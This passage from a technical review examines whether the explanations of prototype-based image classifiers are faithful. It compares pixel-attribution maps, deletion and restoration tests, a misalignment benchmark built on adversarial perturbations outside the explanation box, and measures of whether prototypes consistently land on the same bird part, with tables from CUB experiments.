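A prototype whose box shows only branches suggests that the model recognises birds by their surroundings. Xu-Darme and colleagues used CUB's bird outlines to check how often this impression comes from the method used to draw the box. They took the 2% of pixels that each map ranked highest and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of those pixels fell on the bird. The table shows the percentage of background patches, again for prototypes first and test photographs second.

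| Model and backbone | Upsampling | PRP | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, full photographs | 35.4 / 51.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 8.7 / 14.5 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped photographs | 2.0 / 8.8 | 1.3 / 8.0 | 1.0 / 6.1 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped photographs | 15.4 / 23.3 | 10.0 / 16.6 | 11.4 / 19.9 |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes and half of its test patches appear to show background with upsampling, but only one prototype does with PRP. For ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, the choice of map matters much less and the backbone matters more, since VGG-19 gives many more background patches than ResNet-50 with every method.

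Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that upsampling creates a false impression of bias. The deletion results support this, since masking the pixels that upsampling highlighted hardly changed ProtoTree's scores. But PRP's 0.5% doesn't show that ProtoTree ignores the background. A patch passes if about 50 of its 1,000 pixels touch the bird, so a map of randomly scattered pixels would usually pass whenever the bird filled more than 5% of the photograph. The test therefore favors diffuse maps over compact ones in the wrong place. It does establish that PRP nearly always finds some evidence on the bird, whereas upsampling often shows none.

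Background prototypes also remain in PRP maps of other models. Schlinge and colleagues chose PRP for ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a model whose classes share prototypes, partly because of the comparison by Xu-Darme and colleagues. On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPool's highlighted areas overlapped the background most and ProtoPNet's least. Removing ProtoPNet's supposed background prototypes with the original pruning method hardly changed its result. Schlinge and colleagues ran these map-based tests only on CUB. They limited one group of the tests this way because PRP takes so much computing.

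### What ProtoPFaith's factor of a thousand compares

Wolf and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance, but they set each one to 0 and measured the squared distance to the prototype. They used the training photograph that supplied the prototype, so the distance started at zero and could only rise. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve, becomes more negative as the distance grows.

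| Training images and backbone | Upsampling | ProtoPFaith | Ratio, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNeXt-50 | −0.000446 | −3.72 | 8,300 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | −0.000223 | −2.85 | 12,800 |
| Dogs, ResNeXt-50 | −0.001767 | −1.85 | 1,050 |
| Chest X-rays, plain convolutional network | −0.001360 | −8.82 | 6,500 |

The claim that ProtoPFaith does better by a factor of more than 1,000 in every experiment comes from a ratio of two areas, which becomes very large when the smaller area is close to zero. The factor therefore doesn't mean that ProtoPFaith's map is a thousand times as accurate. A ResNet trained on chest X-rays produced a ratio of about 2.7 million, but its training had collapsed, leaving only three distinct prototypes.

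ProtoPFaith is compared only with ProtoPNet's upsampled map, so the results don't show whether it is better than PRP or noisy gradients, which take far less compute. The test also suits ProtoPFaith, because Shapley values measure what happens when a baseline value replaces pixels, and the test replaces pixels with a fixed value. The upsampled map isn't calculated by replacing pixels.

This result seems to conflict with that of Xu-Darme and colleagues, who found that masking the pixels chosen by upsampling cut the scores of ProtoPNet's bird prototypes by about 60% on the training photographs. The logarithm in the original score may explain part of the difference. If the squared distance rises from 0 to 0.03, that score drops from 9.21 to 3.53, a loss of 62%, while a test of the distance itself records only the change of 0.03. The same small disturbance can therefore look serious in one test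 and negligible in the other. The models and the masking also differed, so the logarithm is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Restoring pixels to a random image

Carmichael and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction. They started with an image of random noise, restored the real pixels one at a time in the order given by the map, and measured how quickly the prototype's score recovered. They averaged the results over the prototypes of each image's class and over 50 images. An area under the curve near 1 means the score recovered almost at once, so higher is better here. The area can exceed 1 because a partly restored image sometimes scores higher than the original.

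They tested upsampling, PRP and a map of their own, which gives each pixel the highest similarity of any cell whose receptive field contains it. Every pixel in the best cell's receptive field therefore gets the top value. The code for PRP worked only on ResNets, so the three-way comparison covers just two networks. The last two columns show the percentage of pixels that had to be restored before the score reached its original level.

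| Map | Area, ResNet-18 | Area, ResNet-50 | Pixels needed, ResNet-18 | Pixels needed, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive field | 0.98 | 0.58 | 4.1 | 72.8 |
| PRP | 0.95 | 0.34 | 25.4 | 100.0 |
| Upsampling | 0.88 | 0.42 | 96.8 | 97.8 |

PRP beat upsampling on the ResNet-18 but did worse than it on the ResNet-50, where the score didn't recover until every pixel was restored. Carmichael and colleagues' own map did best on both. It also beat upsampling on all eight other backbones, with areas of 0.90 to 1.02, compared with 0.80 to 0.90 for upsampling.

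The ResNet-50 result is a reason not to treat PRP as a reference map, but it comes from one network and has no reported spread. That network also differed in kind from the one in the deletion test. Carmichael and colleagues cut both ResNets short to limit their receptive fields, which on average covered 15% of the image in the ResNet-18 and 70% in the ResNet-50, and replaced the squared distance with a cosine distance. PRP's second step divides the score according to squared differences, so it may fit a cosine model less well, though that wouldn't explain why PRP did so much better on the ResNet-18.

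The results don't include a random ordering for comparison, which would make the areas easier to interpret. Upsampling's area of 0.88 on the ResNet-18 looks high for a map that needed 96.8% of the pixels for full recovery. Presumably the score rose most of the way early and then stalled just below its original level.

### Why deletion and restoration disagree

Deleting pixels shows which ones a match needs, while restoring them shows which ones are enough. Suppose either the eye or the beak would be enough for a good match. Deleting the eye then does little, because the beak remains, but restoring the eye brings back the whole score. If the match needs both, deleting the eye ruins it and restoring the eye alone does little. The same ranking, with the eye first, would therefore do well only on the restoration test in the first case and only on the deletion test in the second.

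Both tests also give the network images unlike any it was trained on. Black specks across a bird's wing add new edges, and a convolutional network may react to those edges as much as to the missing feathers. Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped at 2% for this reason. Even so, masking random pixels lowered the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes by an average of 23% on cropped birds and 40% on cars. Some of PRP's advantage in the deletion test could therefore come from scattering its pixels more widely than upsampling does. The random map scatters them more widely still and does much worse than PRP, so scattering can't account for all of the advantage.

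Restoration probably favours the opposite kind of map. A compact block of real pixels contains intact edges and textures, while the same number of isolated pixels surrounded by noise may contain nothing that the network's filters respond to. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found this pattern in models that label every part of an image. The map made by altering whole regions did best on deletion, but one of the gradient methods did best on insertion (restoring pixels), which tended to favour broader maps. The study therefore does not rank methods by insertion alone.

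*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (April 2026) compares pixel maps for ordinary classifiers on CUB. Its own method works back through the encoder to the pixels, while the other methods upsample coarse maps to the size of the image, as ProtoPNet does. The area under its deletion curve was 0.164, against 0.409 for the best of the other methods (lower is better), and it also did better on insertion. Score-CAM, one of the upsampling methods, overlapped the bird's outline best but had a deletion area of 0.426. A map can therefore cover the bird well and still rank its pixels poorly, which is another reason not to judge prototype maps by whether they land on the bird. These classifiers have no prototypes, so the study supports the case against upsampling only by analogy.

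The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Blacking out a crow's wing changes very little, however much the match depends on the wing. An average colour would remove the crow's wing but might leave a grey bird almost untouched. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (July 2026) tests maps for vision transformers with two replacements. The first is the average value of each colour channel. The second, part of a procedure called ROAD, estimates the missing pixels from the rest of the image and adds a little noise, which avoids hard edges. The study removes the least important pixels first, up to 90% of the image, so a high area under the curve is a good result, whereas it is a bad one in the test by Xu-Darme and colleagues.

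According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to recover the network's original score with the image sequence and reference image used in the test. The study optimises maps directly for insertion, then examines the network's internal computation of that score. A partly restored bird could reach the original score through different internal features, so a map could pass the test without locating what the network used in the full photograph.

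### Contributions that add up exactly

When a PRP map spreads over most of a bird, it is hard to tell whether the prototype depends on all of that area. *ProtoMask* (2025) raises this problem about its own ProtoPNet visualizations, whose PRP maps were widely dispersed. It restricts the input image to one segmented part, such as the head, before passing it to the network, which limits how much an inaccurate map can mislead.

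Another approach is to build the network so that each pixel's contribution can be computed exactly. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) does this while comparing each new image with a few training images per class. It represents whole images instead of patches, and its B-cos layers multiply their input by weights that depend on how well the input lines up with them. For any one image, the whole network is equivalent to multiplying the pixels by a single matrix, so each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight in that matrix.

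Wolf and colleagues tested SIC on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made of five kinds of part: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can redraw a bird without its beak, so the test image contains no black patch. SIC did better than both ProtoPNet and an ordinary B-cos network on eight of nine measures of explanation quality. It scored only 0.72 out of 1 on correctness, which compares each part's importance in the explanation with the effect of removing that part. The researchers suggest that some of the shortfall comes from adding up the contributions within each part without allowing for the part's size.

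Exact contributions can also fail to predict the effect of a removal for a more basic reason, which is that removing one input can change what the others contribute. For example, suppose a B-cos unit has weights (0.6, 0.8) and inputs (3, 4), and its output is the weighted sum multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the weight and input vectors. The vectors point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, of which the first input contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2. Without the first input, the weighted sum is 3.2 and the cosine falls to 0.8, so the output is 2.56. The output has fallen by 2.44, which is the first input's 1.8 plus a drop of 0.64 in the second input's contribution.

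BagNet beat SIC on correctness by 4 percentage points. The network classifies small patches separately and combines the results, so removing a beak can change only the contributions of patches that contained part of the beak.

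## Can changes outside the box alter the match?

Deletion tests alter the pixels that a map ranks highest, whereas Sacha and colleagues leave the pixels inside the box alone and alter the rest of the photograph. If a prototype's score depends only on the woodpecker's head inside its box, changes to the tail, the tree trunk or the sky shouldn't affect it. When they do, the explanation is spatially misaligned.

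The formal definition of this misalignment is the largest difference that any change outside the highlighted pixels can make to the prototype's similarity map:

Δ = max over altered images of ‖original similarity map − new similarity map‖

If Δ is zero, nothing outside the highlighted region matters. No useful model could literally reach zero, because pasting a second woodpecker's head into an empty corner should raise the map's values there. Nobody can try every possible image either. The benchmark therefore tests only how far small changes outside the box can lower the prototype's best score.

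### Searching for a harmful change

For each test photograph, the benchmark works as follows:

1. It finds the prototype with the highest score, whatever species it belongs to.
2. It stretches that prototype's similarity map to the size of the image and draws the smallest rectangle around all values above the 90th percentile.
3. It computes how each pixel outside the rectangle affects the score, and shifts these pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
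4. It repeats the third step 40 times, with a limit of 0.01 on each shift and 0.4 on the total.

This search, called projected gradient descent, is a standard way to make adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to mislead a network. A shift of 0.4 would be conspicuous if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, but on the standardised scale that ImageNet networks usually take, it is about 9 per cent of the range from black to white.

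If the map has one round peak, the box is about 80 pixels wide and covers 13 per cent of the photograph, so the search can alter the other 87 per cent. Using Chen and colleagues' 95th percentile would shrink the box and make the test harder to pass.

### Measuring the damage

Sacha and colleagues compare the original and altered photographs in four ways and average the results over the test set.

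Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old box and the new one, where the overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an 80 by 80 pixel box moves 11 pixels to the right. The boxes share 69 × 80 = 5,520 pixels and together cover 2 × 6,400 − 5,520 = 7,280. The overlap is 0.76, so the location change is 24%. A move of one cell, or 32 pixels, would give 57%.

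Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's best score falls. If the head prototype's score drops from 2.40 to 1.83, the activation change is 24%.

Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other species that now score higher than the chosen one. Accuracy change is the drop in the percentage of photographs that the model classifies correctly.

The table gives the 2023 results for four models with a ResNet-34 backbone on CUB, averaged over three training runs.

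| Model | Location change, % | Activation fall, % | Rank change | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

ProtoPNet's scores depend on pixels outside its boxes. Its average location change could result from every box shifting by 11 pixels, or from about a quarter of the boxes moving somewhere else entirely while the rest stayed put. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, which would mean very different things to a user.

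Which model does worst also depends on the measure. ProtoPool's boxes move the most, but it loses the least accuracy. ProtoTree loses the most accuracy, 12.1 percentage points, even though its scores fall by only 6.5%.

A narrower receptive field seems to help. With a VGG-16 backbone, ProtoPNet's activation fell by 7.0%, compared with 23.7% with the ResNet, and its location change was 17.9%. Sacha and colleagues think the receptive field is the likely reason, although the two backbones differ in other ways. Accuracy still fell by 6.1 points, nearly as much as with the ResNet.

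### Training the model to ignore what lies outside

Sacha and colleagues propose two changes to training. The first is an alignment loss, which requires a second pass through the network. After the normal pass, the program picks a random prototype of the correct species and sets every pixel outside that prototype's highlighted area to zero. It runs the masked image through the network and compares the two similarity maps:

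Alignment loss = ‖similarity map of the full image − similarity map of the masked image‖

If the tail contributes to a match on the head, hiding the tail changes the map and increases the loss, so training pushes the network to rely less on the tail. The extra pass lengthens training by about 40% on average.

The second change, masking augmentation, takes almost no extra time. It randomly places one to six rectangles on half of the training photographs, each between a tenth and half of the image's width and height. It fills each rectangle with grey or random noise, or adds noise to the existing pixels. The network then can't depend on the whole bird being visible.

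The next table shows how each change affected ProtoPNet on CUB. The alignment loss has a weight of 10, the largest the researchers tried.

| Training | Location change, % | Activation fall, % | Rank change | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| Alignment loss | 18.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 73.3 | 66.5 |
| Masking | 16.7 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
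| Both | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |

Masking alone accounts for much of the improvement and also makes the model more accurate on unaltered photographs. Adding the alignment loss roughly halves the remaining location change but lowers accuracy by two to three points. Someone who cares mainly about correct predictions would do better with masking alone.

TesNet did best overall with masking alone, which reduced its location change to 9.0% and its drop in activation to 0.1%. For ProtoTree, masking and a weaker alignment loss reduced the location change from 27.7% to 20.7% and the drop in activation from 6.5% to 1.7%.

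ProtoPool barely improved. Its location change went from 31.8% to 30.0%, and its activation fall went from 11.2% to 8.4%. Its score is the maximum of the similarity map minus the map's average, so it is already higher when a match stands out from the rest of the image. Sacha and colleagues suggest that this left less room for improvement. But ProtoPool started with the largest location change of the four, so it had plenty of room to improve on that measure.

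Masking alone did not work for ProtoPNet on the Stanford Cars photographs as it had elsewhere: activation fell by 28.3% with masking and 28.4% with ordinary training. The alignment loss alone reduced the fall to 1.7%, but the altered photographs still lowered the model's accuracy by 10.2 points, as much as before. Only masking and the alignment loss together fixed both problems, with an activation fall of 1.3% and an accuracy drop of 1.4 points. But masking alone helped TesNet on cars as well.

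The mask's sharp edge seems to matter for the alignment loss. When the researchers dimmed pixels in proportion to their similarity instead of blacking out everything outside the region, the loss generally did not help TesNet or ProtoTree.

### Crafted changes and ordinary ones

If a change outside the box lowers the score, the score depends on pixels outside the box. The benchmark is therefore direct evidence against the claim that only the highlighted pixels matter. Its altered photographs also stay closer to the originals than those in a deletion test, which blacks out parts of the image.

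But the size of the fall doesn't measure how much of a match normally comes from outside the box. Many tiny effects can add up when a search pushes them all in the same direction. Outside an 80 by 80 box, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 131,328 values. Suppose each affects the score by only 0.00001 per unit. Shifting every value by 0.4 in whichever direction lowers the score would reduce it by 0.53, which is 22% of a score of 2.40. Shifting each by 0.4 in a random direction would typically change the score by about 0.0015, because the effects mostly cancel out.

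Ordinary image classifiers are also vulnerable to crafted changes, so the benchmark measures a mixture of misalignment and general sensitivity. Running the same search inside the box, or on a ResNet-34 without prototypes, would help separate the two, but the published comparisons include neither. The remedy, training on noisy, partly hidden photographs, may shrink the area that a prototype uses, or may just make the network less sensitive to small changes everywhere.

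A good result also doesn't guarantee that the match will withstand changes outside the box. A forty-step search can miss a more harmful change, and the benchmark tests only the strongest prototype in each photograph, although an explanation usually shows several.

Schlinge and colleagues replaced the search with random noise. They drew each box from a PRP map, using the 95th percentile, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 outside it for each of the five strongest prototypes in each photograph. PRP's boxes worked best for PIP-Net and second best for ProtoPNet, whose best matches moved more. The boxes were less reliable for ProtoPool.

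This is closer to the ordinary variation a camera might produce, but it is a weak test of dependence. Noise of that size should leave a bird's tail easy to recognise, so a prototype that relied heavily on the tail could still pass. The result reflects the quality of the PRP maps as well as the model, and it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures because the boxes and the changes both differ.

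The names of the measures also differ between papers. Sacha and colleagues abbreviate location change as PLC, while Schlinge and colleagues call that measure VLC and use PLC for how far the best match moves on the feature map. *This looks like what?*, a review of 53 papers, lists spatial misalignment and the lack of standard evaluation among the open problems for prototype models.

### The same movement on different scales

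Activation drops are hard to compare between models because the models use different similarity formulas, which also complicate deletion tests. If a change outside the box raises the squared distance between a prototype and its best match from 0.10 to 0.19, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score drops from 2.40 to 1.83, or 23.5%. ProtoTree's original score is e to the power −d, where d is the distance, not its square. The same change lowers that score from 0.729 to 0.647, or 11.3%. The formulas could therefore explain much of the gap between the benchmark's drops of 23.7% for ProtoPNet and 6.5% for ProtoTree.

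To find out why TesNet's scores fell so little, Sacha and colleagues retrained it without the special losses that shape its feature vectors. The fall in activation shrank from 3.4% to 2.2% without one loss and to 1.6% without two. They conclude that the main reason for the small fall is probably TesNet's similarity function, which projects each feature vector onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. The experiment doesn't show whether that function makes matches more stable or only makes the same instability look smaller.

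Rank change avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, but it also depends on how many prototypes could overtake the chosen one. In Schlinge and colleagues' models, ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for CUB and ProtoPool has 205. If the models in the benchmark were of similar size, ProtoPool's rank change of 4.5 would be about 2% of its prototypes, while ProtoPNet's 13.5 would be less than 1%.

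Accuracy change is the easiest measure to compare, but it is the least informative about the box. The search targets one prototype, but the altered pixels can also shift the scores of all the others. A wrong prediction may therefore have little to do with the prototype whose box the benchmark left unchanged.

### Results for transformers

Ma and colleagues ran this benchmark on ProtoViT in 2024 and found that the model did about as well as the convolutional models, or better, even though attention lets every patch of a transformer draw on the whole image. In 2026, Janusz and colleagues added results for ProtoQuant and for InfoDisent, another interpretable classifier that leaves its backbone unchanged. ConvNeXt-Tiny, in the third row, is a convolutional network.

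| Model and backbone | Location change, % | Activation fall, % | Rank change | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT, DeiT-Small | 21.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 20.3 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.4 | 0.11 | 13.7 | 83.7 | 67.2 |

(Both papers also list ProtoTree, but their rows for it repeat ProtoPNet's figures for everything except location. The original benchmark has the correct ones.)

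The measures can disagree badly for the same model. InfoDisent's boxes and scores hardly move, so it looks almost perfectly aligned by those two measures, but its accuracy falls by 16.5 points, more than that of any other model in these comparisons. Its rank change is also the highest, perhaps because many of its scores are so close together that a tiny drop in one puts it below others.

ProtoQuant's very small fall in activation with DeiT-Small needs similar caution. Its score is a softmax, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well one learned vector matches a patch compared with all the others. If the best vector's term is 1,000 times the sum of the others, the score is 0.999. If that ratio drops to 100, the score falls only to 0.990, a change of less than 1%. When the score is close to 1, the match can therefore change considerably with little effect on the score. The model's small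 loss of accuracy is better evidence that its decisions are stable.

ProtoQuant's location change of 20.3% is still close to ProtoViT's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this change to inaccurate methods of drawing the match. That may be right, but the user would still see the box move.

For ProtoViT, Ma and colleagues also measured how the model's design affects location change. With neither the coherence loss nor the rule that patches must be neighbours, location change was 35.9%. Adding either one alone left it above 31%, while adding both lowered it to 21.7%. When they also stopped subtracting the class token from each patch token, it fell to 17.8%, and accuracy dropped by about a point. They expected the drop in location change because subtracting the class token brings information about the whole image into every patch.

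Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoViT is not completely immune to misalignment. Its prototype activation fell by only 2.9% under the benchmark's small changes, but the model could hardly classify birds when Tomczyk and colleagues left it only the explained regions. Their test was much harsher because the benchmark leaves the rest of the bird in the picture, where it can still contribute to a prototype's activation.

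## Does a prototype pick out the same part every time?

Chen and colleagues argued that a prototype stands for one recognisable part because its nearest patches generally show the same thing. But those patches come from the photographs that the prototype matches best, so they can make it look more consistent than it is. A prototype's ten nearest patches could all show gull's feet, and it could still match a tail or a rock in half of the photographs of its species.

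### Moving a match from the head to the belly

For resemblance to explain a decision, patches that the network scores as similar should also look similar to a person, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* tests each direction with a separate experiment on ProtoPNet.

The first starts with a photograph in which a head prototype correctly matches the bird's head. A search adds faint noise to the head and to a patch somewhere else, such as the belly, to make this difference as large as possible:

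average similarity at the belly − average similarity at the head

Each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range from black to white, which a person can hardly see. In the published examples, after such changes, the head prototype matched the belly with a very high score, and the network still classified the species correctly.

The researchers tested this on 200 test photographs that the network classified correctly, trying to move the five strongest prototypes in each. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs for a ResNet-18 and 93.0% for a ResNet-34. The rate for a single prototype may be much lower. Adversarial training, which includes such altered photographs, cut these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34.

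Unlike the misalignment benchmark, this search alters the matched patches. It shows that a patch can be very close to a head prototype without looking anything like a head, but it doesn't measure how often that happens without crafted noise. General fragility must again explain some of the result, since an ordinary attack on the species label reduced both networks' accuracy to zero.

### A clue in the compression

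The second experiment uses only JPEG compression. The researchers picked 100 of the 200 CUB species at random, compressed every photograph of those species to 20% quality, and trained ProtoPNets on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together. Something similar could happen by accident if photographs of different species came from different sources.

Compression leaves marks that a person barely notices, but here a network can use them to tell which half of the species a bird belongs to. The three networks reached 80% to 82% accuracy on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% on the originals. Removing the compression from a photograph sharply lowered the score of its best prototype, although the bird looked the same. It also lowered some scores more than others, so a different prototype often scored highest.

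A user could not have seen this. The explanation still showed one bird's head next to another, and the boxes may well have been in the right place, but part of the score came from compression marks that the display doesn't indicate.

Compressing a random half of the images during training made the scores much steadier, though some of the erratic behaviour remained. Accuracy on the original photographs rose to between 76% and 78%.

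### Colour, shape or texture?

Even without a planted clue, a picture of a patch doesn't show which of its features count. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measured this by changing one visual property of a photograph at a time. They shifted its hue, reduced its saturation or contrast, bent its shapes with a wave-like distortion, or smoothed away its texture. The importance of a property for one match is

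importance = original similarity − similarity after the change

with both similarities taken at the same cell. To describe a prototype in general, they average these differences over all the training photographs and weight each one by its original similarity. Otherwise, photographs in which the prototype finds nothing would pull every average towards zero.

Suppose a prototype scores 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5 on three photographs, and 2.0, 2.4 and 0.5 after a change of hue. The differences are 2.0, 0.6 and 0, and their plain average is 0.87. Weighting each difference by the original score gives (4.0 × 2.0 + 3.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0) / 7.5 = 1.31.

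To make the importance scores comparable, Nauta and colleagues adjusted the five changes until each moved the network's feature vectors by the same average distance. In a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone, hue, shape and texture mattered a lot for some prototypes and little for others. Saturation and contrast usually had moderate effects.

Some prototypes matched images on features other than those their pictures suggested. For one showing red webbed feet, hue mattered most and shape hardly at all, though a person might take the feet as a sign of a swimming bird. Its closest matches from other species also had red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye but had a low hue score, and its closest matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched birds of other colours because of its speckled texture.

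One weakness of the method is that smoothing the texture can also blur shapes. Another is that each change affects the whole photograph, so a high hue score doesn't prove that the colour inside the box was what mattered. Nauta and colleagues also report that scores from training and test photographs don't differ significantly, but their p-values are close to zero, which would normally indicate a significant difference.

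### Checking matches against annotated parts

CUB's annotations let researchers check where a prototype lands in every test photograph of its species. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turned this check into two scores. They enlarge the similarity map to the size of the image, place a 72-by-72-pixel box around its highest point, and list which of the 15 annotated body parts fall inside.

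For each prototype and each part, they compute

share = test photographs of the species with the part in the box / all test photographs of the species

A prototype is consistent if its largest share is at least 0.8. The two scores are then

Consistency score = consistent prototypes / all prototypes

Stability score = average, over prototypes, of the share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after noise

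The noise is random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table works through an invented species with 30 test photographs and two prototypes.

| Number of photographs | Prototype A | Prototype B |
|---|---|---|
| Beak in the box | 27 | 2 |
| Forehead in the box | 25 | 1 |
| Right wing in the box | 1 | 16 |
| Belly in the box | 3 | 13 |
| Same parts after noise | 21 | 15 |

Prototype A's largest share is 27/30 = 0.90, so it is consistent, but prototype B's is 16/30 = 0.53, so it is not. Since one of the two prototypes is consistent, the consistency score is 50%. The stability score is the average of 21/30 and 15/30, or 60%.

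A prototype can pass the consistency test without showing whether it stands for the beak or the forehead, because the box covers about a tenth of the image and often contains both. The stability test, which checks whether the box contains the same parts after noise is added, is stricter in that a shift of a few pixels counts as a change if it moves the forehead out of the box. But a box with no bird parts before or after the noise counts as stable, so a prototype that always landed on the sky would get a perfect score.

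In the first results, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five backbones, so at least two thirds of its prototypes did not consistently highlight the same part. The table shows the 2022 figures for DenseNet-121, in per cent.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.5 | 24.4 | 73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 24.9 | 58.9 | 80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 48.5 | 55.3 | 81.5 |
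| Deformable ProtoPNet | 61.4 | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| TesNet | 63.1 | 66.1 | 84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 68.1 | 67.6 | 85.4 |

Deformable prototypes scored well here, but the score is based on a single box at the peak of the map. It doesn't measure whether each movable part stays on its own piece of the bird.

### Keeping deep cells in line with shallow ones

The model in the last row adds two components to a revised ProtoPNet. One of them, shallow-deep feature alignment, relies on the small receptive fields of a network's early layers, whose cells still describe their own patch of the image. For every pair of cells in the deep feature map, the program computes the cosine between their vectors. It does the same for the corresponding blocks of a shallow map and penalises the gap:

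Alignment loss = average over all pairs of max(|deep cosine − shallow cosine| − 0.1, 0)

Suppose a wing cell and a sky cell have a cosine of 0.2 in the shallow map and 0.7 in the deep one. The gap is 0.5, and the pair adds 0.4 to the sum. Training adjusts only the deep map. Swapping the deep map's rows and columns would usually produce a large loss, so this loss discourages scrambling that would put every box in the wrong place. A deep cell can still use distant pixels, provided the pattern of similarities roughly matches the shallow map's.

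The other component, score aggregation, lets each prototype contribute only to its own species. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing must also not match the almost identical wing of a field sparrow, which may push it towards some other part. With DenseNet-121, score aggregation raised consistency from 52.9% to 65.3%, and the alignment loss raised it further to 68.1%. The alignment loss had a larger effect on stability, raising it from 61.5% to 67.6%.

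But Carmichael and colleagues point out that this model omits projection. Its prototypes may therefore stay on one part more reliably than ProtoPNet's but be less closely tied to the training patches that represent them.

### Training two views to agree

PIP-Net, the source of the example with the sun and the dog, is designed to keep each prototype on one part by changing what the network learns from. Each number in a cell's feature vector is the score of one prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. A softmax makes the scores in each cell add up to 1, so a cell can't score highly for two prototypes at once.

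During training, the program makes two altered versions of each photograph and compares the cells that show the same patch. If u and v are the two cells' lists of prototype scores, the loss for that pair is

−log(u · v)

Suppose there are three prototypes, and both cells give 0.9 to the first and 0.05 to each of the others. The dot product is 0.815 and the loss is 0.20. If the second cell gives its 0.9 to a different prototype, the dot product falls to 0.0925 and the loss rises to 2.38. The network could also keep this loss low by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so another loss encourages every prototype to appear in each batch of images. PIP-Net first trains its backbone on these two losses, without species labels, and then learns to classify.

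Both views come from the same photograph, so the loss trains the network to treat a wing as the same part when its colours change, but doesn't directly train it to match the wings of two different birds.

Schlinge and colleagues found in 2025 that, with this training, PIP-Net's matches were more stable than those of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool under mild changes to whole photographs, including slight blur, noise, JPEG compression and shifts in colour. On CUB, though, all three models had low part consistency, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. Prototypes often seemed to show one clear thing in a single photograph but several different things across the test set. PIP-Net had scored much better on its own purity measure, but that measure covers only the ten nearest training images, which again are the best matches.

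These consistency figures are not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues. Schlinge and colleagues drew their boxes from PRP maps, and their formula averages the shares over body parts instead of taking the largest. If the average includes parts the box never touches, a prototype that always landed on only the beak would score 1/15. They also gave PIP-Net a 7 by 7 feature map instead of the original 28 by 28, which makes it harder to single out a small part.

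### Grouping the features of a stronger backbone

The best recent scores come from models built on DINOv2, whose features already group similar parts of objects quite well. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, make each prototype the average of a cluster of patches instead of adjusting it by gradient descent:

1. DINOv2 turns the photographs into patch tokens, and a separate step discards the background.
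2. For each species, the program assigns every remaining token to one of five prototypes, with roughly equal numbers going to each.
3. Each prototype moves gradually towards the average of its tokens.
4. The prototypes then stay fixed while a newly added transformer block learns to classify. A further loss pulls each token towards its own prototype and away from the other four.

The equal division keeps the five prototypes from all crowding onto the head, but it may split a large wing into several pieces. Zhu and colleagues measure this crowding with a distinctiveness score, which is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes of a species' prototypes. The table gives results, in per cent, on CUB for DINOv2's ViT-B backbone with five prototypes per species.

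| Model | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3 | 63.8 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8 | 80.4 | 10.3 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPool | 29.3 | 57.5 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 58.6 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 90.4 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 67.8 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
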